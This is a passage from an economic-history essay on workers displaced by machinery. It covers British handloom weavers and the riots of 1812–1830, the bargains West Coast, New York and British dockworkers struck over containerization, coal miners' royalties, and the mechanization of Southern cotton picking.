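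The counts are rough too. Wood gives exactly 240,000 weavers for every year he lists between 1820 and 1831, which looks more like a repeated estimate than a count. The journalist Edward Baines thought there were still 250,000 in 1834. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the MP John Maxwell spoke that May of 500,000 handloom weavers in distress, but he was probably including weavers of wool, linen and silk.

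Rising prices made the loss worse. The cost of living was about 10 per cent higher in the early to mid-1820s than at the start of the century, according to the price index that Acemoglu and Johnson prefer, by the economic historian Robert Allen. The 1835 committee calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a week's earnings would buy, and averaged the four figures. That average fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds in 1818–25.

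### Pay fell before the power loom spread

*What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a short account of this research from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, attributes the collapse in weavers' wages to the spread of the power loom between 1800 and 1820. The dates don't fit this very well, because about 85 per cent of the fall in weavers' pay between 1806 and 1830 had already happened by 1820, when power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, argues almost the reverse: hand weaving had become so cheap that manufacturers saw little to gain from buying expensive machines.

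Overcrowding is a better explanation for the early fall in pay. High pay had drawn people into a trade that anyone could enter, and they kept coming after it dropped. War disrupted exports for years, and after 1815 discharged soldiers were looking for work. Wood's series shows 56,000 more weavers in 1820 than in 1806, but if his averages are right, their combined weekly earnings fell from about £184,000 to £99,000.

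The power loom kept pay from recovering. In earlier slumps, weavers could expect merchants to need them again when trade improved. From the 1820s, manufacturers met new orders for plain cloth with machines and used handloom weavers mainly for fancy work or for extra output at busy times.

Many weavers stayed in the trade anyway. Some disliked the factory's fixed hours and overseers, and at home a family could work and eat together. There were also few jobs to move to. Cotton mills did not expand fast enough to absorb many weavers until the 1820s, and they preferred to hire women and children, who were cheaper and easier to discipline. So weavers worked longer for less, and by the 1830s contemporaries described days of 14 to 16 hours, six days a week.

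### Petitions and old laws

Weavers asked Parliament for help long before the power loom was a serious threat. An act of 1800 let them take pay disputes to arbitrators, but employers found ways around it, and an amending act of 1804 was no more effective. The weavers then petitioned for a legal minimum wage. Some employers also wanted one because it would stop rivals from undercutting them. A witness from Blackburn said in 1808 that the town's smaller manufacturers had generally petitioned for it and that very few objected.

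The government introduced a minimum wage bill in May 1808 and withdrew it when MPs attacked it. In 1811 a Commons committee stated the general principle that Parliament should not interfere with a person's freedom to sell his labour on whatever terms he chose. This attitude was fairly new. *The Industrial Revolution* points out that MPs had been noticeably more sympathetic in 1795, when they debated a minimum wage for farm labourers.

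The weavers also appealed to existing laws. The Statute of Artificers of 1563 required a seven-year apprenticeship in many trades and allowed magistrates to set wages, though hardly anyone still enforced it. Magistrates in Scotland had similar powers over pay, and in 1812 Glasgow weavers persuaded them to approve a list of rates. The employers refused to pay, the weavers went on strike, and the authorities jailed their leaders. When Lancashire weavers asked Parliament to enforce the English law, it repealed the wage clauses in 1813 and the apprenticeship clauses in 1814. Most MPs regarded them as obsolete restrictions on trade. Cotton weavers would have had trouble relying on the apprenticeship clauses anyway, since so many of them had never served an apprenticeship.

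### The Luddites and the loom-breakers

The Luddites, who named themselves after a fictitious leader, Ned Ludd, mostly worked in trades other than handloom weaving. *What the Luddites Really Fought Against* (Conniff, 2011) dates the start of their protests to March 1811. The first were framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-operated frames that had been in use for two centuries. They objected to employers who hired untrained workers and used the frames to make shoddy goods. In Yorkshire the Luddites were croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears, and they attacked machines that did the same job.

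Cotton weavers joined the machine-breaking only in the north-west, where crowds attacked power-loom mills at Middleton and Westhoughton in April 1812. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death that year. The government sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties, and courts hanged more than twenty people.

The weavers rose up in April 1826, during a severe slump. About 60,000 of east Lancashire's 150,000 inhabitants were handloom weavers, according to The Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'*. Over a few days, crowds moved from town to town and smashed more than a thousand power looms. Soldiers fired on them at Chatterton and killed several people. The law allowed mill owners to claim riot damages from local taxpayers, but it gave weavers no claim for the loss of their trade. Unlike British army officers and French guild masters, the weavers had never paid the state for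 a privilege.

### The threshing machine riots of 1830

Farm labourers broke machines on a much larger scale in 1830. Threshing, or beating grain out of the husk, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and farmers could employ women and boys to run it. From August, labourers in the south and east of England burned haystacks, demanded money and destroyed threshing machines, often after sending letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". They attacked 514 machines in the second half of the year.

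Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, mostly for farm sales or listing a maker's customers, and added machines described in farming surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of those with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of those with at least one.

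Farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the machines' effect on rioting. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, much as Bai and Jia used small rivers in China. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer riots, though before 1830 they had been no more peaceful than others.

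In the simpler comparison, each recorded machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots. With soil as the instrument, the estimate rises to about 6.5, which is hard to believe because the average parish had 0.3 riots. The gap is probably due largely to machines missing from the records. Caprettini and Voth know of 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, but only 36 of these had a machine advertised. If the records included about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect would be nearer 0.7 riots for each actual machine, which is still large.

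Machines had about a third as much effect in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, where labourers could more easily leave for other work. They had more effect where landowners had enclosed a large share of the common land, leaving labourers nowhere to keep a cow. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive because they could not use the soil method on the smaller samples.

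The army put down the riots and the courts passed 252 death sentences, though the government carried out only a few. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé still thought the labourers had been unusually successful, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Farmers could do without the machines more easily than cotton manufacturers could do without power looms, since plenty of unemployed men could thresh by hand. Farmers were also vulnerable to arson, because haystacks were easy to burn at night.

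### Did the riots help to pass the Reform Act?

The riots may also have helped change who could vote. Before 1832 at most 3 per cent of the English population could vote, and Manchester had no MP of its own. Many weavers had come to believe this was why Parliament ignored them. In August 1819 about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand reform. Cavalry charged the crowd and up to 18 of them died, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Parliament responded by restricting public meetings.

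In November 1830, at the height of the Swing riots, the Whigs, who favoured limited reform, took office under Earl Grey. Grey told the House of Lords that he aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution". After his reform bill passed its second reading in March 1831 by 302 votes to 301, he called an election to get a larger majority.

In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the results of that election with earlier ones. Each extra riot nearby raised reformers' share of seats by 0.47 percentage points. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect, and the riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them.

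Aidt and Franck conclude that the riots explain about half of the reformers' gain, from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent of seats. But the average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, and at their estimate of 0.47 percentage points per riot, these would account for about 4.5 points, or a third of the 13.7-point increase. When they used travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent, where the riots began, as an instrumental variable, or compared matched constituencies, they found effects two to five times as large. The larger of these estimates would explain the whole increase.

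In a later study, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck looked at how MPs voted in March 1831 and found that rural riots had made no difference. Violence in the towns had some influence, but petitions and peaceful campaigning mattered more. The two results are compatible because most MPs did not live in the places they represented, whereas the voters of a small market town could see the haystacks burning. The riots seem to have helped reform by influencing the 1831 election, after the reform bill had passed its first close vote without their help.

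The rioters had frightened voters into sharing power with the middle class. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to men in the towns who occupied a house worth at least £10 a year, and to better-off tenants in the counties. This roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4 and 6 per cent of the population. Farm labourers got nothing from the Act, and very few handloom weavers lived in a £10 house.

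### What the reformed Parliament told the weavers

The act did give the weavers one useful ally. Oldham, electing its own MPs for the first time, chose John Fielden, a cotton manufacturer who believed in a legal minimum wage. He and Maxwell pressed for an inquiry, and the Commons appointed a committee in 1834. Hansard records that Maxwell brought a petition from 12,000 weavers in Perth when he asked for the committee's reappointment in March 1835.

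The committee sympathised with the weavers and recommended a bill to relieve them, but the Commons would not pass one that regulated wages. In Hansard's *hand loom weavers*, Maxwell asked for a much weaker bill that would only publicise the prices employers paid for weaving. Charles Poulett Thomson, the minister responsible for trade, denied that the government had obstructed Maxwell. In December 1837, according to Hansard, another MP complained that Thomson had sat on the committee and knew the facts but had still not pressed the government to act.

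A royal commission reported in 1841 that there were too many weavers for the work available, and that no law could raise their pay for long. It advised them to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. The forecast was reasonable, but the advice was no help to a weaver of fifty who had no other skill.

Poor relief was the nearest thing the weavers had to compensation. Before 1834, many parishes used local taxes to top up weavers' earnings. That year Parliament passed a new Poor Law meant to stop such payments to people fit for work and offer them the workhouse instead, but officials in the north often kept paying because they had nowhere to put so many people.

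Large numbers of weavers then joined the Chartists, who campaigned from 1838 for votes for all men and a secret ballot. Their 1839 petition had about 1.3 million signatures, and the Commons refused to consider it by 235 votes to 46. The 1842 petition had more than 3 million, and the Commons refused again, by 287 to 49. The historian and MP Thomas Macaulay opposed the second petition because he thought voters without property would use their power to take other people's. By the time most working men in the towns could vote, after 1867, there were hardly any handloom weavers left.

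Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* credits England with learning from the collapse of handloom weaving, and mentions the Factory Act of 1833 and the repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept bread expensive. Neither helped many weavers. The Factory Act regulated children's work in mills, not in cottages, and by the time Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, the number of handloom weavers had already fallen by about three-quarters.

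### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the time, at first thought machinery posed no danger to workers. He told the House of Commons in 1819 that it "did not lessen the demand for labour". In 1821 he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, and admitted that his opinion had changed considerably.

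He argues from the example of a capitalist who has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. His workers produce goods worth £15,000 a year, so he can take £2,000 in profit and pay the same wages again. One year he has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the others produce £7,500 of goods. He takes his usual £2,000 and has £5,500 left for wages. His capital is still £20,000 (7,000 + 7,500 + 5,500) and his profit is unchanged, but he now has 58 per cent less to spend on labour. A machine can therefore be worth building for its owner even when it leaves workers worse off.

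Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He thought owners would save more as goods got cheaper, which could raise demand for labour again, and that a country which rejected machines would lose its capital to other countries.

Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind, since he entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee on the Poor Laws while weavers were protesting. This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Ricardo's example isn't about weaving, and several economists have noticed how closely it resembles an argument John Barton put to him in 1817. He rejected that argument then, so something must have made him reconsider.

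### Bargaining power, or too many weavers?

Acemoglu and Johnson use the weavers to argue against what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that higher productivity eventually raises wages. Employers decide whether to hire based on how much one more worker would add to output, not on average output per worker. A power loom greatly raises that average but may leave an employer with no use for another weaver. In their account, workers can still gain if cheaper production creates more work elsewhere, as machine spinning did for weavers, or if new technology creates new kinds of jobs, as railways did later. The power loom had little of either effect for several decades.

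They add that workers need enough power to claim a share of the gains. Until 1824 the Combination Acts banned unions, while employers could informally agree not to hire one another's workers. Factory hands worked with the new machines, but their real pay fell by about 10 per cent between 1806 and 1820 and then rose little until about 1850. Mule spinners in the same industry earned far more than most factory workers. They were well organised and could stop a mill by walking out, though they were also harder to replace.

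Bargaining power explains less about what happened to the handloom weavers themselves. They had no vote and no strong union in the 1790s either, yet they earned good money because merchants were short of weavers. Their pay kept falling after Parliament legalised unions in 1824. A union might have slowed the fall by keeping newcomers out, but that would have been very difficult in a trade spread over thousands of cottages.

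The more optimistic view is that wages eventually rose and the weavers' children found other work. Economic historians agree that real wages across the country were growing steadily by the late 1830s, but disagree about the size of the rise. Gregory Clark estimates that real wages rose by 51 per cent between 1815 and 1851, while Robert Allen puts the figure at 25 per cent and Charles Feinstein at 21 per cent. The estimates differ mainly because each uses its own measure of prices. The cotton mills also added 326,000 jobs between 1820 and 1862, more than the number of handloom weavers at their peak.

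Many of those jobs must have gone to weavers' sons and daughters, since the mills were in the same districts and women and children made up most of the early workforce, but the national figures do not track individual families. A child's mill wages often fed a weaver's household. A man who started weaving at twenty in 1800 was in his late fifties before wages began to rise steadily, and few mills would have hired him.

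## How dockworkers bargained over the shipping container

Between 1960 and 1977, the labour used to handle a ton of cargo on the US Pacific coast fell by more than four-fifths. Dockworkers, whom Americans call longshoremen, nevertheless got far better terms than the handloom weavers had. Employers paid them to accept new machines and, in several ports, guaranteed their income even when there was no work.

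### Why fewer men could still stop trade

Until the 1960s, gangs of men loaded most ships largely by hand, stacking sacks, barrels and crates in the hold, and a ship could spend a week in port. A shipping container is a large steel box of standard size. Workers can pack it far inland, and a crane can lift it aboard still packed. Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979) puts the labour per ton at 1.195 hours in 1960 and 0.213 hours in 1977, though some of the fall came from other machines and changes in working rules.

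A port now needed fewer dockworkers, but those who remained could do as much damage by striking. A container ship is expensive and earns nothing while it waits, and few places have the cranes to unload it. Levinson (2012), in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology*, describes a 2012 strike by a few hundred office clerks at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. It affected about $1 billion of trade a day because thousands of dockworkers refused to cross the clerks' picket lines.

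The Pacific coast union also had very little competition. In 1938, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977), federal officials ruled that dockworkers along the entire coast should bargain as one unit, so a shipping line could not escape a strike by sailing to another port on the coast. Employers hired through halls they ran jointly with the union, which made it hard to bring in replacement workers.

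### The West Coast agreement of 1960

The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) had used this power to win rules that limited how hard its members worked and spread the work among more of them. A load on the ship's hoist could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. Men often had to move cargo from one pallet to another on the dock before it went aboard. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes gangs with eight men in the hold where two or four were usually enough, so four worked while the others drank coffee and played cards.

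By 1957, union president Harry Bridges and his colleagues doubted that they could keep machines out permanently. Trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo from ships, and the government might intervene if the union refused to change. According to Keesling, the union decided informally to let employers "buy out the property rights" that its members had acquired in the old rules.

Employers had talked for years about sharing the gains from mechanization. In May 1960, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966), they instead offered a guaranteed wage in exchange for freedom to mechanize. The two sides eventually agreed on a fixed sum, so employers would keep any savings beyond it.

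The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) sets out the terms the employers' association and the union reached that October. The union let employers bring in machines and decide how many men a job needed. The minimum number in the hold fell from eight to four, with extra men for cargo moved by hand. Double handling ended, and the weight limit remained only for work still done by the old methods. In return, employers promised not to speed up individual workers or lay men off because of the new methods.

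The employers also agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, making $29 million in all. At least $11 million of it was for the wage guarantee.

| Benefit | Who could claim it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Wage guarantee | Men who were short of work because of new machines or methods | Enough to bring average pay up to 35 hours a week |
| Retirement | Men with 25 years' service | $7,920 at 65, or the same sum in 36 monthly payments from 62 |
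| Disability | Men with at least 15 years' service | $2,640 to $7,920 |
| Death | Families of men with at least 5 years' service | $2,640 to $5,000 |

The guarantee did not cover a slump in trade, so members still carried the risk of a recession. Employers also had protection against the commitment problem, because they could withhold up to $13,650 from the fund for each day of an unauthorised strike.

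In a letter about automation at the Port of Los Angeles, the employers' association, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019), called containerization an advance "included in" the 1960 agreement. But Bridgman (2021), in *Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First*, notes that the negotiators did not discuss containers, which seemed to be a specialized technology for domestic routes. The memorandum deals with pallets, hoists and gang sizes. The union had sold its control over working methods without knowing how much containers, the most important new method, would be worth.

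### Who got nothing, and what employers saved

Only fully registered longshoremen and clerks, known as A men, could claim from the fund. It excluded casual workers and B men, who were on probation and had second call on the work. FoundSF's *B Men and Automation* objects that even among A men, only those with long service and near retirement could expect the large bonus. More than a third of the members who voted opposed the agreement. Eric Hoffer, a writer who worked on the San Francisco docks, said his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions it had inherited from an earlier one.

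The payment was modest when divided among the whole workforce. Lincoln Fairley, then the union's research director, counted 16,002 registered members in 1960 (Air Freight News, 2023, *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path to...*). The $29 million comes to about $1,800 each, or somewhat more per eligible man if the count includes B men. At the basic rate of $2.82 an hour and 35 hours a week, $1,800 was roughly 18 weeks' pay, spread over five and a half years.

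Keesling cites a 1966 estimate that employers had made a net gain of $120 million, about $7,500 for each registered worker and four times what they paid into the fund. Keesling's own table implies that dock labour would have cost about $128 million more between 1961 and mid-1966 if a ton had still taken as many hours as in 1960. Carlsson puts the saving at about $200 million but does not explain the figure.

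These estimates probably make the bargain look worse for the workers than it was. They assume that hourly pay would have risen just as fast under the old rules. In Keesling's table, an hour of dock labour cost employers 43 per cent more in 1966 than in 1960, while labour cost per ton rose only from $4.94 to $5.02. Much of the productivity gain therefore went to longshoremen as higher pay. Employers would also have brought in some of the machines without an agreement, though the economist Paul Hartman, whom Keesling cites, thought that ending the old rules was the most important source of the gain.

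Members complained more about heavy work than about unemployment. Employers used their new freedom to lift bigger loads without always buying machines to move them. The men called these loads "Bridges loads". By 1963 the union was demanding that employers mechanize faster. In June 1965 an arbitrator ordered the employers to provide more forklifts and winches.

### The 1966 renewal and the strike of 1971

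Trade grew so quickly, partly because of the Vietnam War, that average hours never fell below 35 a week. The wage guarantee paid out nothing, leaving about $13 million unspent. Most of this went in payments of $1,223 each to 8,726 longshoremen who had been fully registered in 1960 and were still working in 1966.

This experience made the guarantee look unnecessary, and the 1966 contract dropped it. Employers agreed to pay $34.5 million over five years, raised the retirement bonus to $13,000 and increased the pension from $165 to $235 a month. They penalised men who delayed retirement in the hope of a better bonus. Members approved the contract overall, but majorities in the large ports of Wilmington (California), Portland, Seattle and Tacoma voted against it.

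During the talks, employers had offered half the wages they would save by removing the remaining restrictions. The final contract again set a fixed sum, which turned out to be cheap for employers. Judging from Keesling's figures, rising productivity after 1966 saved them more than $200 million in labour costs by the end of 1970. The offer would have applied to only part of those savings, since much of the improvement came from containers rather than rule changes, but even a quarter of the total would have exceeded the entire fund.

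Container cargo at West Coast ports grew from 494,000 tons in 1960 to 8.7 million in 1970. Hours of dock work fell by about a quarter between 1966 and 1970, so the union had given up its guarantee just before its members needed it. The loss was uneven because employers could now hire skilled crane and machine operators permanently instead of taking the workers the hiring hall sent. FoundSF's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed*, which is hostile to the union's leaders, says these "steady men" worked long hours while most men at the hall were down to three days a week.

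In July 1971 the union shut all 56 Pacific ports. Its members struck for 134 days in all, with a break when President Nixon obtained a court order, in the longest dock strike in the country's history. A chronology by the Pacific Maritime Association (2025) shows that employers had already offered A men a guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week, while the union wanted 40 for A men and 35 for B men. The settlement gave A men 36 hours, one more than the employers' offer, and B men 18, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969-July 1975*. Employers also agreed to pay $1 a ton on certain containers that other workers packed or unpacked near the ports, but a federal judge ruled the charge illegal within months.

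The restored guarantee lasted, and the union kept its promise of no layoffs. The workforce fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, mainly because older men retired and the union and employers restricted hiring. Those who remained did well. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025) puts average earnings for full-time registered members at $243,000 in 2024. The employers have an interest in publicising high pay, and the average leaves out part-time and casual workers, but dock work is still clearly one of the best-paid manual jobs in the United States.

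Customers waited longer for their share of the gains. Bridgman found that containers raised productivity immediately, but spending on benefits absorbed the savings, so labour costs per ton at the main US ports did not fall substantially until about a decade later. Keesling's table shows an earlier fall on the Pacific coast, of about 30 per cent between 1966 and 1970, though it may leave out some of those benefits. Both sets of figures are consistent with a union that could claim a large share of the gains from the technology that replaced its members.

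### New York's guaranteed annual income

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represented dockworkers from Maine to Texas, resisted containers for longer. In its 1964–65 settlement, New York employers promised regular longshoremen at least 1,600 hours' pay a year, and the union let employers cut the standard gang from 20 men to 17. Members at first rejected the deal and went on strike. Time's *They'd Rather Strike Than Work* estimated that the strike cost the economy about $67 million a day. After another long strike in 1968–69, the guarantee rose to 2,080 hours, a full year's pay at 40 hours a week.

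The New York promise was more generous than the West Coast's because it replaced a man's income until he retired. It was also expensive, because thousands of men reported to the hiring halls each morning, found no work and drew their pay. Employers covered the cost with charges on cargo, which gave shipping lines a reason to use other ports. The employers gradually tightened the rules on who could claim and offered men money to leave.

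Still, the scheme survived for decades. New York had largely closed its register of dockworkers to newcomers in the 1960s, so the number of claimants fell as men retired, while the number of containers subject to the charge kept growing. Levinson reports that a tax on containers was still funding payments to displaced New York longshoremen in 2005.

Air Freight News suggests that West Coast ports did better because their union cooperated. Fairley's figures show that registered ILWU membership fell by 10 per cent in the 1960s, compared with 35 per cent for longshoremen on the East and Gulf coasts. This is weak evidence that cooperation made the difference, because trade with Asia was growing fast and came through the Pacific ports, and the eastern registers initially included many men who worked only occasionally.

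### Britain's National Dock Labour Scheme

British dockworkers got their protection from Parliament. Employers had traditionally hired the men they needed for each half-day and sent the rest home unpaid. From 1947 the National Dock Labour Scheme reserved dock work in the ports it covered for registered men. It also gave the unions half the seats on the boards that controlled registration and discipline, so an employer could hardly dismiss a registered docker without union consent. In 1967 employers took the registered men on permanently.

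Containers soon threatened those jobs, partly because companies could pack and unpack them at inland depots outside the Scheme. In July 1972 a court jailed five dockers for picketing a depot in east London, and strikes spread until the authorities released the men a few days later. A national dock strike followed. Under the settlement, men who left could get up to £4,000. If a docker's employer closed, another employer in the port had to take him on, a guarantee dockers came to regard as a job for life.

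However, the Scheme had a serious weakness because it applied only to certain ports. Felixstowe, on the east coast, had been too small to include in 1947, so it could hire and organise its workers without the boards' approval. By the 1980s it was Britain's largest container port. Dockers in London or Liverpool could still strike, but they handled a shrinking share of trade. The number of dockers in the Scheme also fell, from around 80,000 in its early years to about 9,400 in 1989.

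Margaret Thatcher's government announced in April 1989 that it would abolish the Scheme. It offered up to £35,000 to registered dockers who lost their jobs in the following 18 months, and less to those who lost them later. The maximum was about two and a half years' pay for an average man in full-time work. The government could afford to be generous because so few dockers were left. Paying them all the maximum would have cost about £330 million. Employers delayed the union's strike until July by challenging it in court, and by then Parliament had passed the abolition. The strike collapsed after three weeks, and thousands of dockers took the money.

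A British docker in 1989 got a far larger payment than a Californian docker in 1960, but he lost the protection that had produced it, which rested on a law that a new majority in Parliament could repeal. The West Coast union bargained while it controlled every major port on the coast, and it kept that control afterwards.

### Coal miners and a charge on every ton

American coal miners had made a similar bargain ten years before Bridges. In 1950 John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, signed a contract with the main soft-coal companies. The union accepted machines that cut and loaded coal, and the companies paid 30 cents into a welfare and retirement fund for every ton they mined, a rate that rose to 40 cents in 1952. The fund paid retired miners $100 a month, covered medical care and built ten hospitals in the Appalachian coalfields.

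Charging by the ton seemed sensible, because machines would reduce the number of miners but not necessarily the amount of coal mined. Employment in soft-coal mines fell from about 416,000 in 1950 to about 170,000 in 1960. Output also fell by about a fifth, as railways switched to diesel and households to oil and gas. Some companies stopped paying the charge or mined without the union. The charge stayed at 40 cents until 1971, by which time inflation had reduced its value by about a third.

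The fund had promised more than it could pay. In the early 1960s it cut the pension to $75 a month, sold its hospitals and withdrew medical cover from many unemployed miners, including men who had lost their jobs to the machines. Poor management made things worse. In 1971 a federal judge found that the trustees had left tens of millions of dollars at a union-owned bank in accounts that paid no interest.

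New York's container charge drew on growing trade and supported a closed group of claimants, whereas the miners' fund had to support more and more retirees from less and less union coal. Later contracts reorganised the miners' benefits and changed how companies paid for them, but production kept moving to non-union mines, many of them in the West. In 1992 Congress made companies that had signed earlier contracts pay for their retirees' health care. It used interest from a fund for cleaning up abandoned mines to cover retirees whose employers no longer existed.

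The pensions needed a separate rescue. Murray Energy, the last large company paying into the main pension plan, went bankrupt in October 2019. Two months later Congress authorised annual payments from the Treasury, which protected the pensions of roughly 90,000 miners and their dependants. The federal agency that insures such plans was running out of money and could not easily have absorbed the loss. The bill also had support in both parties because senators from the coal states wanted it. They argued that the government owed the miners a pension, since the first welfare fund dated from a 1946 agreement that Lewis signed with federal officials while the government was running the mines.

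### The 2024 strike and the limits on automation

Dockworkers now bargain mainly over cranes and vehicles that need no driver. On 1 October 2024 about 45,000 ILA members stopped work from Maine to Texas, in the first strike across all the East and Gulf coast ports since 1977. President Biden declined to seek the kind of court order Nixon had used. The strike ended after three days, when employers offered to raise wages by 62 per cent over six years and both sides postponed negotiating over automation until January.

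In December 2024, President-elect Donald Trump publicly backed the union, arguing that the harm automation did to workers far outweighed the money it saved. The two sides reached a deal on 8 January 2025, a week before the deadline, and nearly 99 per cent of voting members approved it in February.

The contract runs until 30 September 2030. It keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that works without human involvement. Employers can introduce partly automated cranes, but they must agree on staffing with the union and add workers when they add cranes. The union also won a larger share of the container royalties, payments that began as compensation for work lost to containers.

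In the 1960 bargain, Bridges's union let employers decide how many men a machine needed and took money in return, whereas under these terms the ILA got higher pay and kept a say in staffing. The ILWU has kept to its 1960 approach, accepting automated equipment in its 2008 contract. Terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach now move containers with driverless machines, although members protested in 2019 when another Los Angeles terminal planned to do the same.

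Automation also led to a dispute in Canada, where employers in British Columbia locked out more than 700 port foremen in November 2024. The foremen's union wanted staffing guarantees as a terminal in Vancouver automated. The lockout stopped container traffic at the country's largest port, and within about a week the federal labour minister ordered the port to reopen and sent the dispute to binding arbitration.

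## What happened to Southern sharecroppers when cotton picking was mechanized

Southern sharecroppers had no union that could stop a harvest the way dockworkers could stop a port, and most Black sharecroppers could not vote. When machines took over cotton picking in the 1950s and 1960s, nobody offered sharecroppers a buyout or a guaranteed income. Yet Black Southerners won the vote in those same years, even as demand for their labour collapsed.

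### What planters gave and what they got

Sharecroppers farmed land owned by a planter, who also supplied a house, a mule, tools and seed and took about half the crop. They lived on credit from the planter or a local merchant until the harvest, often at high interest. The planter usually kept the accounts, and a family could work all year and end it in debt. Children worked too, and Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* mentions ten-year-olds who picked 150 pounds a day for a dollar or less. The South had about 776,000 sharecroppers in 1930, according to census figures, and roughly half of them were white.

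Alston and Ferrie (1993), in *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South*, argue that planters and workers also had an unwritten contract. Workers gave faithful service, and planters provided what wages could not easily buy, such as credit, medical care and help with the law. The most important was protection from violence, since Black Southerners could not rely on the police or the courts. Planters benefited because loyal workers needed less supervision and were less likely to leave before the harvest.

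These contracts were less voluntary than the word suggests. Southern states made it a crime to be out of work and homeless, and barred planters from hiring away each other's workers. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) quotes a team of anthropologists who found that planters used threats of violence to control their workers, and that tenants chose between landlords partly by how violent they were reputed to be. Some of the protection that planters offered was therefore against violence by other planters.

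Hornbeck and Naidu's model shows why this kept labour cheap:

plantation wage = wage elsewhere − value of protection − yearly cost of moving

A worker who valued a planter's protection, or could not afford to leave, would accept less than the going wage in the North.

Federal welfare threatened the arrangement, because a family with a government pension or relief payments would depend less on the planter. In *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture* (1985), Alston and Ferrie argue that Southern legislators resisted the welfare programmes of the 1930s because they wanted to keep farm workers cheap and dependent. Their book-length account, *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* (1999), describes how landowners and merchants from the plantation counties controlled the Democratic Party in the South. The party hardly ever lost there, so its members stayed in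 Congress for decades and rose to chair important committees, which put them in a strong position to resist.

The Social Security Act of 1935 left farm and domestic workers out of both old-age pensions and unemployment insurance. Planters wanted this exclusion, and so did Treasury officials, who doubted that they could collect payroll taxes from millions of scattered farms and households.

### Tractors, then pickers

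Tractors came before mechanical pickers. Hornbeck and Naidu cite an estimate that replacing mules with tractors reduced the labour needed by 30 per cent. But planters still needed every available worker at harvest, so they had little reason to let families go in the spring.

From 1933 the New Deal paid landowners to grow less cotton. Many planters evicted sharecroppers, or rehired them by the day and so avoided sharing the payments. By 1950 the number of sharecroppers had fallen to about 347,000, although machines still picked less than a tenth of the crop. The mechanical picker therefore ended sharecropping but did not start its decline. Most of the people the machine displaced were day labourers, many of them former sharecroppers.

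International Harvester began producing its mechanical cotton picker commercially in 1948. The machine pushed rotating, barbed spindles through the plants to pull out the cotton. *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008) traces how quickly the machine spread.

| Region | Machines passed 10% of the harvest | Machines reached 90%, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| West (Arizona, California, New Mexico) | 1951 | 1962 |
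| Delta states (Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri) | 1953 | 1967 |
| Southeast (Alabama, Georgia, the Carolinas) | 1960 | 1969 |
| United States | 1951 | 1967 |

By 1969 machines harvested 96 per cent of the national crop, according to Invention & Technology's *Farmall Tractor*.

Cost explains much of the regional pattern in mechanization. *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) estimates that in 1949 machine picking in the Delta states cost 9.4 cents per pound of cleaned cotton, against 11.8 cents by hand. In the Southeast, where yields were lower, machines did not become cheaper than hand picking until around 1960. Even planters with picking machines needed people to thin and weed the young plants until good herbicides arrived in the late 1950s, and some planters preferred to let their workforce shrink as families left.

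The mechanical cotton picker spread much faster than its makers expected. In 1947 International Harvester estimated that it could sell 7,113 pickers in all, and by 1963 it had sold more than 24,000. The federal government helped by paying for research into cotton plants, gins and farming methods that would suit the machine. Proposals to retrain or relocate displaced farm workers were not carried out.

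### Did the workers leave before the machines came?

Many planters insisted that they had displaced nobody. They said workers had left for better jobs in the cities and machines had then replaced them. In *The Second Great Emancipation*, Holley (2000) largely agrees, arguing that the picker allowed cotton farming to continue after the labourers had gone.

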